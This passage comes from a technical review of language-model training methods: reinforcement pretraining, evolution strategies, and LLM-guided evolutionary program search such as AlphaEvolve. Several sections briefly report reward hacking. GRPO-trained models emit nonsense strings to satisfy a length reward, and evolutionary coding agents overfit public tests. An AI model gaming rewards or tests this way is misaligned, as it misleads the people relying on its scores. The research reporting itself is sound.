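*PretrainZero* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an independent replication of RPT. It started from Qwen3-4B-Base, used Wikipedia instead of competition mathematics, and tried two ways of choosing the tokens to predict. Training on random tokens was fairly stable. Training on the most uncertain tokens, as in RPT, collapsed, and every rollout in a group ended up with the same reward. In a mathematical solution, an uncertain token is often one that reasoning can determine, such as the result of a calculation, but on Wikipedia it may be an arbitrary name or a formatting error.

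In their own method, the model chooses a span of words to hide in a passage, then tries to restore it from the text on both sides. The model earns more reward for a choice the more often its attempts fail, but none if they all fail, which discourages it from choosing spans that can't be guessed. After 2,000 steps, the 4-billion-parameter model had gained 8.4 points on MMLU-Pro and 10.6 on mathematics. General RLVR afterwards reduced these leads to 2.4 and 2.8 points, much as post-training had reduced RLP's.

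The largest model that Xing and colleagues trained has 30 billion parameters. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also applied RLP to Qwen3-14B-Base, and training on a billion tokens of general text raised its average score from 60.7% to 65.0%. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts RPT to a 1.4-billion-parameter model that can run the same layers several times before it predicts a token. It reports gains of about one point on GSM8K and three on a programming benchmark. Together, these tests make it likely that rewarding predictions of ordinary text can improve benchmark scores in more than one model family. But all of them added only a short period of training to models already trained with next-token prediction, and single-attempt scores can't show capability extension.

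### Reinforcement learning on unfinished models

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, kept the next-token objective and asked how early in pretraining ordinary RLVR can work. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, saved checkpoints, and ran GRPO from each one on school word problems. For comparison, they trained the same checkpoints on one written solution per problem, with and without GRPO afterwards.

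After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. At this stage, some runs that differed only in their random seed failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude them. From 10 billion tokens on, direct reinforcement learning beat supervised training on a single attempt and matched supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, without using any written solutions. This advantage depended on having few written solutions per problem. With about 23 per problem, supervised training alone did better than direct reinforcement learning when the model had 8 or 32 attempts.

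Direct reinforcement learning also raised pass@32. Reinforcement learning after supervised training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, and Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern at larger k. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the supervised stage causes this sharpening, not reinforcement learning itself.

This goes too far, because in Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, reinforcement learning started from base models with no separate supervised stage, and the base models still caught up with the trained ones. The developers of those base models may have included worked solutions in pretraining, which would weaken this objection. But a simpler explanation is that an early checkpoint fails many problems in 32 attempts and so has room to improve, while supervised training makes much of that improvement before reinforcement learning begins. Also, 32 attempts are too few to test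 whether reinforcement learning extends a model's capabilities.

On the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset, direct reinforcement learning did worse than supervised training. A model with 4 billion parameters started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the small model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the small model's pretraining increased its gain enough to match supervised training. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding on synthetic word problems that reinforcement learning needs some relevant pretraining to build on.

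Supervised training also lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them about the same. Bansal and colleagues then averaged a supervised update and a reinforcement learning update at every step. This kept the general abilities and gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but pass@1 was lower.

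Reinforcement learning can work early in pretraining, but that may not be the best time for it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Checkpoints with longer pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning and reached higher final performance. Bansal and colleagues didn't resume pretraining after applying reinforcement learning, so their runs can't show whether early reward would improve the finished model.

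### Is this still next-token prediction?

Suppose the Aimeville sentence misprinted 73 as 72. Ordinary training would raise the probability of "72", RPT would reward a model that boxed it, and RLP would reward the thought with the faulty division. All three methods favour whatever the text contains, true or not. In that sense, RPT and RLP keep the goal of next-token prediction but let the model compute at length before it predicts.

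RPT does change the scoring, though. Like the right-or-wrong reward for diagnoses, it gives the highest average reward for always choosing the most likely answer, whereas RLP, like the ordinary loss, favours predicting the true probabilities. Suppose a sentence names the mayor of Aimeville, who is Anna with probability 0.6 and Maria with probability 0.4. In RLP, a thought that raised the probability of "Anna" to 0.99 would get an average log-probability of −1.85, compared with −0.67 for one that kept the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. RLP is therefore closer to ordinary pretraining than RPT is, even though it drops the ordinary loss.

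*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) sets a stricter standard for moving beyond next-token prediction by defining reward-based pretraining as training on data from the model's own interactions instead of a fixed corpus. RPT and RLP only partly meet this standard, because the model generates the thoughts but the corpus still supplies the passages and the right answers.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) relies less on matching the text. The model writes up to 16 continuations of a passage, each 128 tokens long, and training favours the ones that a second model, acting as a judge, prefers. The experiments include a model trained this way from scratch. The judge could prefer "73" where the text has "72", whereas a reward for matching the text would favour "72". The model would then learn the judge's mistakes instead of the corpus's, with the same risk of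 reward hacking as any learned reward.

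## Experiments that evolve a model's weights

PPO, GRPO, RPT and RLP all rely on backpropagation to compute how each weight affects the probability of a text. Evolution strategies (ES) instead score randomly changed copies of the model, which doesn't require backpropagation. Researchers generally thought this wouldn't work for models with billions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported that ES could match or beat reinforcement learning on models of that size.

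### Estimating a slope from scores

Let F(θ) be the score of a model with weights θ, such as its accuracy on a batch of problems. ES maximises the average score of the model's random neighbours:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

Here ε contains one random number per weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the changes.

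Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, derive the gradient from the identity behind the policy gradient, with sampled weights in place of sampled texts. The log-density of the perturbed weights w = θ + σε is −‖w − θ‖²/2σ² plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to θ is (w − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Multiplying by the score and averaging over N perturbed models gives

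$$\nabla J(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

As with the policy gradient, the score can come from any procedure that returns a number.

Suppose a model has a single weight, σ is 0.1, and the two random numbers are +1 and −1. The model scores 0.6 when the weight is raised by 0.1 and 0.5 when it is lowered by 0.1. The estimated slope is (0.6 − 0.5)/(2 × 0.1) = 0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.1, training would raise the weight by 0.05.

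The method can work even if both neighbours are worse than the current model. If the current model scores 0.60 and its neighbours score 0.58 and 0.54, the estimated slope is still 0.2, and a small enough step upwards would probably help. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports this in large language models. Every perturbed model scored worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving. The paper's explanation is that randomly changing so many weights tends to damage the model, but the differences in damage still show which directions are good, and the average combines them.

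### Noise in the weights and noise in the tokens

GRPO gets varied answers by sampling each token at random from a fixed model. Qiu and colleagues instead randomly perturb the weights once to make each new model, which then writes its most likely token at every position. They argue that this makes training more stable because a long answer no longer depends on thousands of separate random choices. But it partly moves the credit assignment problem from the tokens to the weights, since each perturbed model gets a single score for billions of simultaneous changes.

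ES and GRPO also optimise different objectives. A correct solution that the model samples 30% of the time adds 0.3 to GRPO's expected reward, but it adds nothing to the ES objective unless it is the top output of some neighbouring set of weights. ES also favours weights whose neighbours score well, so weights that score 0.8 with neighbours averaging 0.75 rank above weights that score 0.9 with neighbours averaging 0.5.

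This preference weakens as σ shrinks. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of scores, the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient in very large models if σ falls faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. But if the score only checks whether each model's top output is right, the ordinary gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every top token the same, so σ has to be large enough to change some answers.

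The argument that training can only reinforce what the base model already samples depends partly on the first texts coming from the base model. In ES, they come from perturbed models, which may write things the base model almost never would.

### Training with thirty perturbed models

Qiu and colleagues trained seven instruction-tuned models on the number puzzle Countdown, using 200 puzzles for training and 2,000 for testing. At each of 500 steps, they scored 30 perturbed models, with σ set to 0.001, and standardised the scores as GRPO does within a group. To save memory, they stored only the seed of each perturbation and regenerated the random numbers when needed. They ran PPO and GRPO with the same number of training-puzzle evaluations. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

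| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The average gain was 36.4 points for ES, 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO. In most cases, ES needed less than a fifth of the evaluations to match reinforcement learning. ES used the same settings for every model, whereas PPO and GRPO used the best of four combinations of learning rate and KL coefficient for each model.

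The GRPO baseline was probably weak, though. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same ES code with a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown, GRPO reached 56.4% and ES 53.0% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, while with Llama-3.2-1B GRPO reached 37.6% and ES 15.2%. GRPO won seven of the paper's eight comparisons on Countdown and three mathematics benchmarks, usually by three or four points. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small gap on GSM8K, where five base models averaged 72.07% after plain ES and 73.26% after GRPO. The paper's own version of ES, which gives more weight to problems of suitable difficulty, reached 73.53%. ES therefore seems roughly competitive with well-tuned GRPO, which is surprising for a method that uses no gradients.

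Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES is more stable and less prone to reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer briefly, with a reward that depended only on how close the response's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. If the task was to name a primary colour, any three characters would score as well as "Red". Models trained using GRPO with little or no KL penalty sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, but those trained using ES didn't, even without a KL penalty. Across four runs per setting, the standard deviation of the reward was below 0.01 for ES and between 0.04 and 0.06 for GRPO.

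They suggest that a hack rarely survives small changes to the weights, so it doesn't raise the average score of the neighbours. This is plausible for hacks that produce nonsense symbols, but if a learned reward model overrated long answers, for example, many neighbours could exploit that flaw. The experiment also used only two training prompts and eight test prompts, too few to support a general claim about reward hacking.

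### EGGROLL

Qiu and colleagues' method has to run each perturbed model separately, so large populations are slow. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, gets around this by building each perturbation from two thin matrices. For a layer with m × n weights, it draws A with m rows and B with n rows, each with r columns, and sets

$$E=\frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}AB^{\top}$$

Here r is the rank, which EGGROLL often sets to 1. A full perturbation of a 4,096 × 4,096 layer has 16,777,216 random numbers. At rank 1, A and B have 4,096 each, or 8,192 in total, which is 2,048 times fewer.

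This form also saves time. For an input x, the perturbed layer computes

$$(W+\sigma E)x=Wx+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{r}}A(B^{\top}x)$$

The whole population shares the weights W, so a GPU can do the compute-intensive multiplication by W for all members together, then add a correction for each that takes little compute. Sarkar and colleagues report that this is more than a hundred times faster than ordinary ES for large populations, and reaches up to 91% of the speed of text generation alone. The update can have a rank higher than 1 because it sums many perturbations.

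Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO on RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models. With the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. Recurrent models suit EGGROLL because their memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text, which left room for 1,024 parallel generations, compared with 64 for GRPO. On Qwen3-4B-Base, an ordinary transformer, EGGROLL and reinforcement learning both raised the average across five mathematics benchmarks from 28.0% to 41.4%. EGGROLL scored 8.4 points higher on MATH-500 and 8.8 points lower on Minerva. The reinforcement learning scores came from another paper, though Sarkar and colleagues matched its main settings.

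They also used EGGROLL for pretraining, with next-token prediction as the score. A small recurrent network with 8-bit integer weights reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation. The EGGROLL run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, so it isn't a practical replacement for backpropagation. But it shows that the choice between ES and backpropagation is independent of whether the model is trained on reward or next-token prediction.

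### Bias and variance at low rank

EGGROLL uses an update formula that is exact for full normal perturbations but only approximate for low-rank ones. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) show in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, as a result, the update can differ from the gradient of the neighbours' average score even with an unlimited population. This bias disappears if F is quadratic. For smooth functions, the part due to low rank is roughly proportional to σ²/r when σ is small.

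EGGROLL's average update need not be the gradient of any objective, so there may be no quantity that EGGROLL maximises. Kaya and Hashemi construct a function with a maximum that EGGROLL moves away from, but their example uses a 2 × 2 matrix with σ = 1, far larger than the 0.001 that Sarkar and colleagues used for transformers.

The variance comes from estimating the update with a limited population. If F is close to linear near the current weights and G is its gradient, N random directions, each tried with both signs, give an expected squared error of

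$$\frac{\|G\|^2}{N}\left(mn+1+\frac{2(m+n+1)}{r}\right)$$

For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer at rank 1, the last term adds 16,386 to 16,777,217, an increase of 0.098%. Low rank therefore barely increases the variance, which is huge even at full rank. With 2,000 directions, the typical error would be about 90 times as large as the gradient.

Kaya and Hashemi also propose a more efficient version, LOO-ROLL, which tries each direction with only one sign and uses the average score of the other perturbed models as a baseline. With the same training time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none.

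### Weight drift and forgetting

The noise in these estimates accumulates in the weights. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO. ES had changed most of the weights, while GRPO had left about 95% of them almost unchanged, consistent with the sparse updates that Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues found. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured forgetting on only one benchmark, and that a population larger than 30 would reduce the noise.

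Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain the drift as a random walk. If a direction has no effect on the score, the update in that direction is pure noise. With learning rate α, T steps, d weights and N perturbed models, the expected squared distance is

$$\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with α = 0.00075 and N = 30. The formula predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.00 and 1.84 over the same tasks. Nearly all of the movement under ES was therefore unrelated to the tasks. The model still learned because steps in a useful direction add up, while random steps partly cancel.

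Hoy and colleagues trained separate models on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. 300 steps of ES beat GRPO on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The two methods changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions, yet mixtures of the two sets of weights performed about as well as either one, as expected if most of the changes ES makes don't harm performance.

Too much of it is harmful, because the score doesn't penalise damage to other skills. When the researchers trained one model on the four tasks in sequence, 300 steps per task caused clear losses on earlier tasks. With 100 steps per task, the losses were smaller, but accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, still fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, whereas with GRPO it rose to 78.3%. On a test of instruction-following, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown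 accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% after ES training on the three other tasks, but rose slightly after GRPO training.

Distance in weights is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. After training on Countdown, the KL divergence on Countdown problems was 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO, although ES had moved the weights 87 times as far. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that ES stayed closer to the original model's outputs on their brevity task. But on tasks outside the current training, ES generally changed the outputs more than GRPO did, though the results varied greatly between runs.

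### Searching among existing models

Evolution can also combine models already trained by other methods. In *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes* (2025), Akiba and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good ways to merge models. For example, they merged a Japanese language model with models trained for mathematics.

A simple recipe sets each layer of the new model to a weighted average of the corresponding layers of two parents:

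$$\theta_l=\lambda_l\,\theta_l^{A}+(1-\lambda_l)\,\theta_l^{B}$$

With 32 layers, the algorithm chooses only 32 numbers. It scores a population of merged models, keeps the better recipes, and varies them to make the next population. This is a much smaller search than ES over billions of weights, but it can find only models that the recipe can build from the parents.

Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, uses a single parent, the pretrained model. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes it as drawing many random perturbations of that model, scoring each on a small set of examples, and filtering them by score. Filtering works only if some of the perturbed models are good, whereas ES can learn even when every perturbed model is worse than its parent.

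A merged model might combine one parent's language skills with the other's mathematical skills to solve a Japanese mathematics problem that neither parent solves. To show that merging extends capability, researchers would have to give both parents many more attempts than the merged model and find that they still fail.

### Tests over many attempts

Qiu and colleagues, Abdi and colleagues, and Hoy and colleagues measured accuracy without comparing the models over many attempts, so their results can't establish that evolution extended the models' capabilities. The most suggestive result is that Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy on puzzles rose from 0.1% to 14.4%, while PPO and GRPO barely improved the same model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that perturbing the weights may create better models from which the search can continue. But the original model may already have been able to solve many of these puzzles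 in rare attempts, which a single-attempt score can't reveal.

Sarkar and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B directly on pass@4. The number of different final answers in four samples rose during training, but fell when they trained on pass@1. They say GRPO can't easily do this, although Puri and colleagues achieved something similar with GRPO by rewarding sets of answers. Some of the added variety may be in wrong answers, and four attempts are too few to test for new abilities.

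*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the most direct comparison, measuring pass@k for base models and for versions trained with GRPO and ES. In one set of mathematics tests, GRPO raised the average pass@1 from 47.7% to 52.9%, but raised the average at the largest k only from 77.4% to 78.0%. The paper argues that ES gives broader coverage than GRPO, but this could be because ES loses less of what the base model could already do. Even if ES outperformed the base model at the same k, that wouldn't by itself show that training had extended the model's capabilities.

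## Case reports: evolving programs and prompts with a language model

Unlike evolution strategies, evolutionary program search keeps the model's weights fixed and improves the programs the model writes. Most of the evidence comes from case reports, in which developers describe a problem, a search and a new record. Outsiders can often verify the record, but it is harder to tell how much the language model, the search procedure and the people who set up the problem each contributed to it.

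### One cycle of the search

Suppose we want to place 26 circles of any size in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The candidates are programs that output 26 centres and radii. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system, the user supplies a first program, which can be crude, and an evaluator. Here the evaluator checks that the circles fit and don't overlap, then returns the sum of the radii. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the cycle that follows:

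1. The system picks a parent program from its database, plus some others as inspiration.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt and asks the language model for an improvement.
3. The model returns an edit, usually as lines to find and lines to replace them with.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the new program, with cheap tests first so that it doesn't spend hours on a broken one.
5. It stores the new program with its score and starts again.

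The database holds everything the search has found so far, and this information reaches the model only through the prompt. Like rejection fine-tuning, the method relies on candidates being easier to check than to generate.

A database that kept only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve's database draws on two older ideas that prevent this, islands and MAP-Elites. Islands are separate populations that evolve mostly on their own and occasionally exchange programs. MAP-Elites divides an archive into cells by a feature such as program length and keeps the best program in each cell. If a long numerical optimiser scores 2.63 and a short program that lays out a grid scores 2.50, the short one is kept as the best of its length, and a later edit may combine the two.

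Storing intermediate programs can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find a difficult solution. Suppose a better packing needs three changes, and the model makes each one with probability 1% when it starts from the right parent. The model would need about a million attempts on average to make all three at once, but about 300 to make them one after another. This works only if each change raises the score or at least gets the program into the archive.

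### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, the first well-known system of this kind. It evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines. One task was to build large cap sets, sets of points with no three on a line, in a grid with three positions per dimension. FunSearch needed millions of samples from a small language model, and larger models did not help.

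AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Novikov and colleagues report that it gets better results with better underlying models. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, considers the fall from millions of samples to thousands remarkable and asks for a deeper explanation. Better models are an obvious possible explanation, but AlphaEvolve also gives the model much more context and feedback.

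### Multiplying 4×4 matrices in 48 steps

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices that uses complex numbers and takes 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969, Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice gives 49 for 4×4 matrices.

The language model improved a search program, and that program's numerical optimisation found those 48 products. Each multiplication method corresponds to a way of splitting a certain three-dimensional array of numbers into simple parts, with one part per multiplication. AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that looks for such splittings by gradient descent, and evolved it. It scored each version by the fewest parts the version found and by how many random starts reached that number. After 15 edits, the program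 had a different optimiser, several sources of random noise, and a penalty that pulled the entries towards whole and half numbers.

Novikov and colleagues describe this as the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years, which is true only of methods that work with ordinary numbers and can be applied to blocks of a larger matrix. Winograd had already found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs, but it requires that ab equals ba for all entries. To multiply large matrices, a program divides each one into a 4×4 grid of blocks and applies the method to the blocks. The blocks are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters, so Winograd's method doesn't work on them. Another DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, got down to 47 multiplications in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which 0 and 1 are the only numbers.

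Its practical value is small. Davis points out that one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the published method would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices. Applying it repeatedly to larger matrices saves only 1/49 of the multiplications at each level. If every multiplication were complex, the method would need fewer real multiplications than Strassen's only for matrices with more than 10³² rows.

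The 4×4 case was one of 54 matrix sizes that AlphaEvolve tried. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it improved on the best known method for 14 sizes and matched it for 38, which leaves two where it fell short.

### Successes and missing failures

Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were slight. For the 26 circles, for example, the sum of the radii rose from 2.6340 to 2.6358. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one. The previous record was 592, and the proven upper limit is 868.

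Davis objects that the developers published statements for only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, not for the more than 37 others. They also didn't report how much human time, how many attempts and how much computation each result took. Without these figures, we can't estimate how likely AlphaEvolve is to succeed on a new problem.

Inside Google, AlphaEvolve improved the use of data-centre resources by 0.7% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Davis finds these savings impressive but says Google DeepMind gave too little information to evaluate them in depth. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report Google DeepMind published in May, reports further results at Google and other companies, including a 30% reduction in errors when detecting genetic variants and a 20% reduction in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. In a power-grid problem, the share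 of cases in which a neural network found a feasible solution rose from 14% to over 88%.

The progress report lists no failures. Its claims are also harder to check than a multiplication method, which anyone can verify by hand. For example, a rise from 14% to 88% may partly reflect a weak starting point.

Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller project more fully in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*. The problem is to put as many ones as possible in a grid of zeros and ones without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine crossings. They ran OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, on 51 grid sizes for less than $30 each.

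For three sizes, the search found grids that match upper limits mathematicians had already proved, which settled the exact answer. For example, an 11×21 grid can hold at most 116 ones. For 41 other sizes, Bhan and colleagues found valid grids that fall short of the known upper limits, and they know of no earlier published values. The search reached the optimum for only four of the seven sizes they tried with known answers, so some of the 41 new values are probably too low, although each is a valid lower bound.

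### The matrix multiplication exponent

Mathematicians also study how the number of steps needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows with n. The exponent ω is roughly the smallest number for which about n^ω steps are enough. Applying AlphaEvolve's 48-step method recursively gives an exponent of about 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's, but mathematicians had already proved much better bounds of about 2.37. Those bounds come from a theoretical framework in which any solution to a very large optimisation problem proves an upper bound on ω.

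In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). They first reformulated the problem so that they could solve a version with about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000, and wrote a gradient-descent program for it. This program lowered the bound by about 0.000097, and AlphaEvolve's changes to it brought the total improvement to 0.000162.

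AlphaEvolve therefore supplied about 40% of a very small improvement. Even that share may overstate the value of its edits. Each new program started from the best solution its parent had found, so part of the gain could have come from optimising for longer. A fair test would be to run the original program for the same total time.

Other methods soon improved on this bound. In October 2026, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) reached 2.37115924 in the same framework with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the objective to choose better steps. The same month, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gives a version of that proof that works over every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules of arithmetic. The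 argument doesn't yield a practical algorithm, as *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes in a review of OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics.

OpenAI's proof lowered the bound about 750 times as much as Dupont and colleagues had. AlphaEvolve couldn't have found this proof in their set-up, because the evaluator scored only solutions within the older framework. Dupont and colleagues had written that larger improvements would probably need new mathematical ideas. Their evaluator only returned a bound, though an evaluator can also be a proof checker, as in DeepMind's AlphaProof.

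### Evolution against repeated sampling

To find out what evolution contributes, researchers have to compare it with simpler ways of using the same model. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) makes this comparison on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. AlphaEvolve wasn't available, so the paper uses ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system.

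Their first baseline sampled programs independently and kept the best. The second sampled a batch, showed the model a random selection of the programs that had run without errors, and asked for another batch. This let the model build on earlier programs, but the selection didn't favour those with higher scores. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which gave few hints. Six of the nine results are below.

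| Problem | Better result | AlphaEvolve (budget unknown) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling with earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
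| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Across the nine problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the second baseline did so on six. The comparison is rough because results vary between runs and Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) cite this variation as a reason to repeat each experiment five times when comparing search methods with equal budgets in *TurboEvolve*. Still, the results are good evidence that choosing parents by score matters less at this budget than the case reports suggest.

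This finding may not hold at every budget. On the sphere problem, none of the $20 methods got past 438, while AlphaEvolve reached 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so we can't tell whether its evolutionary search was essential.

The problem's setup made a large difference. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the uncertainty inequality so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods then improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482. AlphaEvolve's original record had been an improvement of only 0.0002. Hints in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve reached its published record in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains advice on circle packing, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

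Records like AlphaEvolve's therefore show that a model, an evaluator, a search procedure and expert guidance can together exceed known results where an exact evaluator exists. They don't show what the model could do without the search. To test that, researchers would need to sample the same model independently, with the same amount of compute and the same guidance, and count how often it reached the record. Even if it never did, the new ability would belong to the whole system, because the search doesn't change the model's weights.

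### What changes during a search

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied the edits these agents make during a search. They recorded 121 runs of 100 steps each, using four open-source systems on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. A language model sorted every edit by type, and its labels agreed fairly well with a human's on a sample of 200 edits.

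The most common edit was adjusting numerical constants. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines exactly matched lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The best program was usually four to six edits away from the first one, so most of the budget went into branches that did not lead to it.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took intermediate programs from runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their constants, using a standard optimiser with 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best score from the whole run. In one case, evolution had reached 0.521 after 100 steps, whereas tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886. The later part of these runs therefore mostly tuned constants, and did so inefficiently. However, evolution had produced the structure of the intermediate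 programs, and runs of 100 steps may be weak evidence about searches with thousands of samples.

Each contest problem had public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which determined the real score. Two of the four systems overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests. This can't happen with circle packing, where the evaluator directly checks what we want. In most practical applications, the evaluator is a sample of cases or a simulation, and a search can exploit the ways it differs from the real goal.

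### Evolving prompts

The same cycle can improve a prompt instead of a program. The system runs the model on some tasks with the current prompt, scores the answers, and asks a model to revise the prompt. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the model write down lessons from earlier attempts to guide the revision.

Suppose a model solves the Aimeville problem but writes "seventy-three" in the box, and the verifier accepts only digits. Under GRPO, the attempt gets a reward of 0, and the model learns to use digits only by sampling answers that contain them and get a higher reward. A model that reads the failed attempt and the verifier's rule can add "write the answer in digits" to the prompt after a single failure. The text of an attempt can contain far more information than a right-or-wrong reward, provided the model interprets it correctly.

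Agrawal and colleagues compare this approach with GRPO and argue that it can outperform reinforcement learning. Where it does, the fixed model must already have been able to do the task when given better instructions. This would suggest that better instructions could also produce some of GRPO's gains on those tasks. It wouldn't show that a prompt can replace training on tasks where the model lacks the necessary skills. A prompt also has a limited length, and the model has to process it again for every new question.

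### Training the weights during the search

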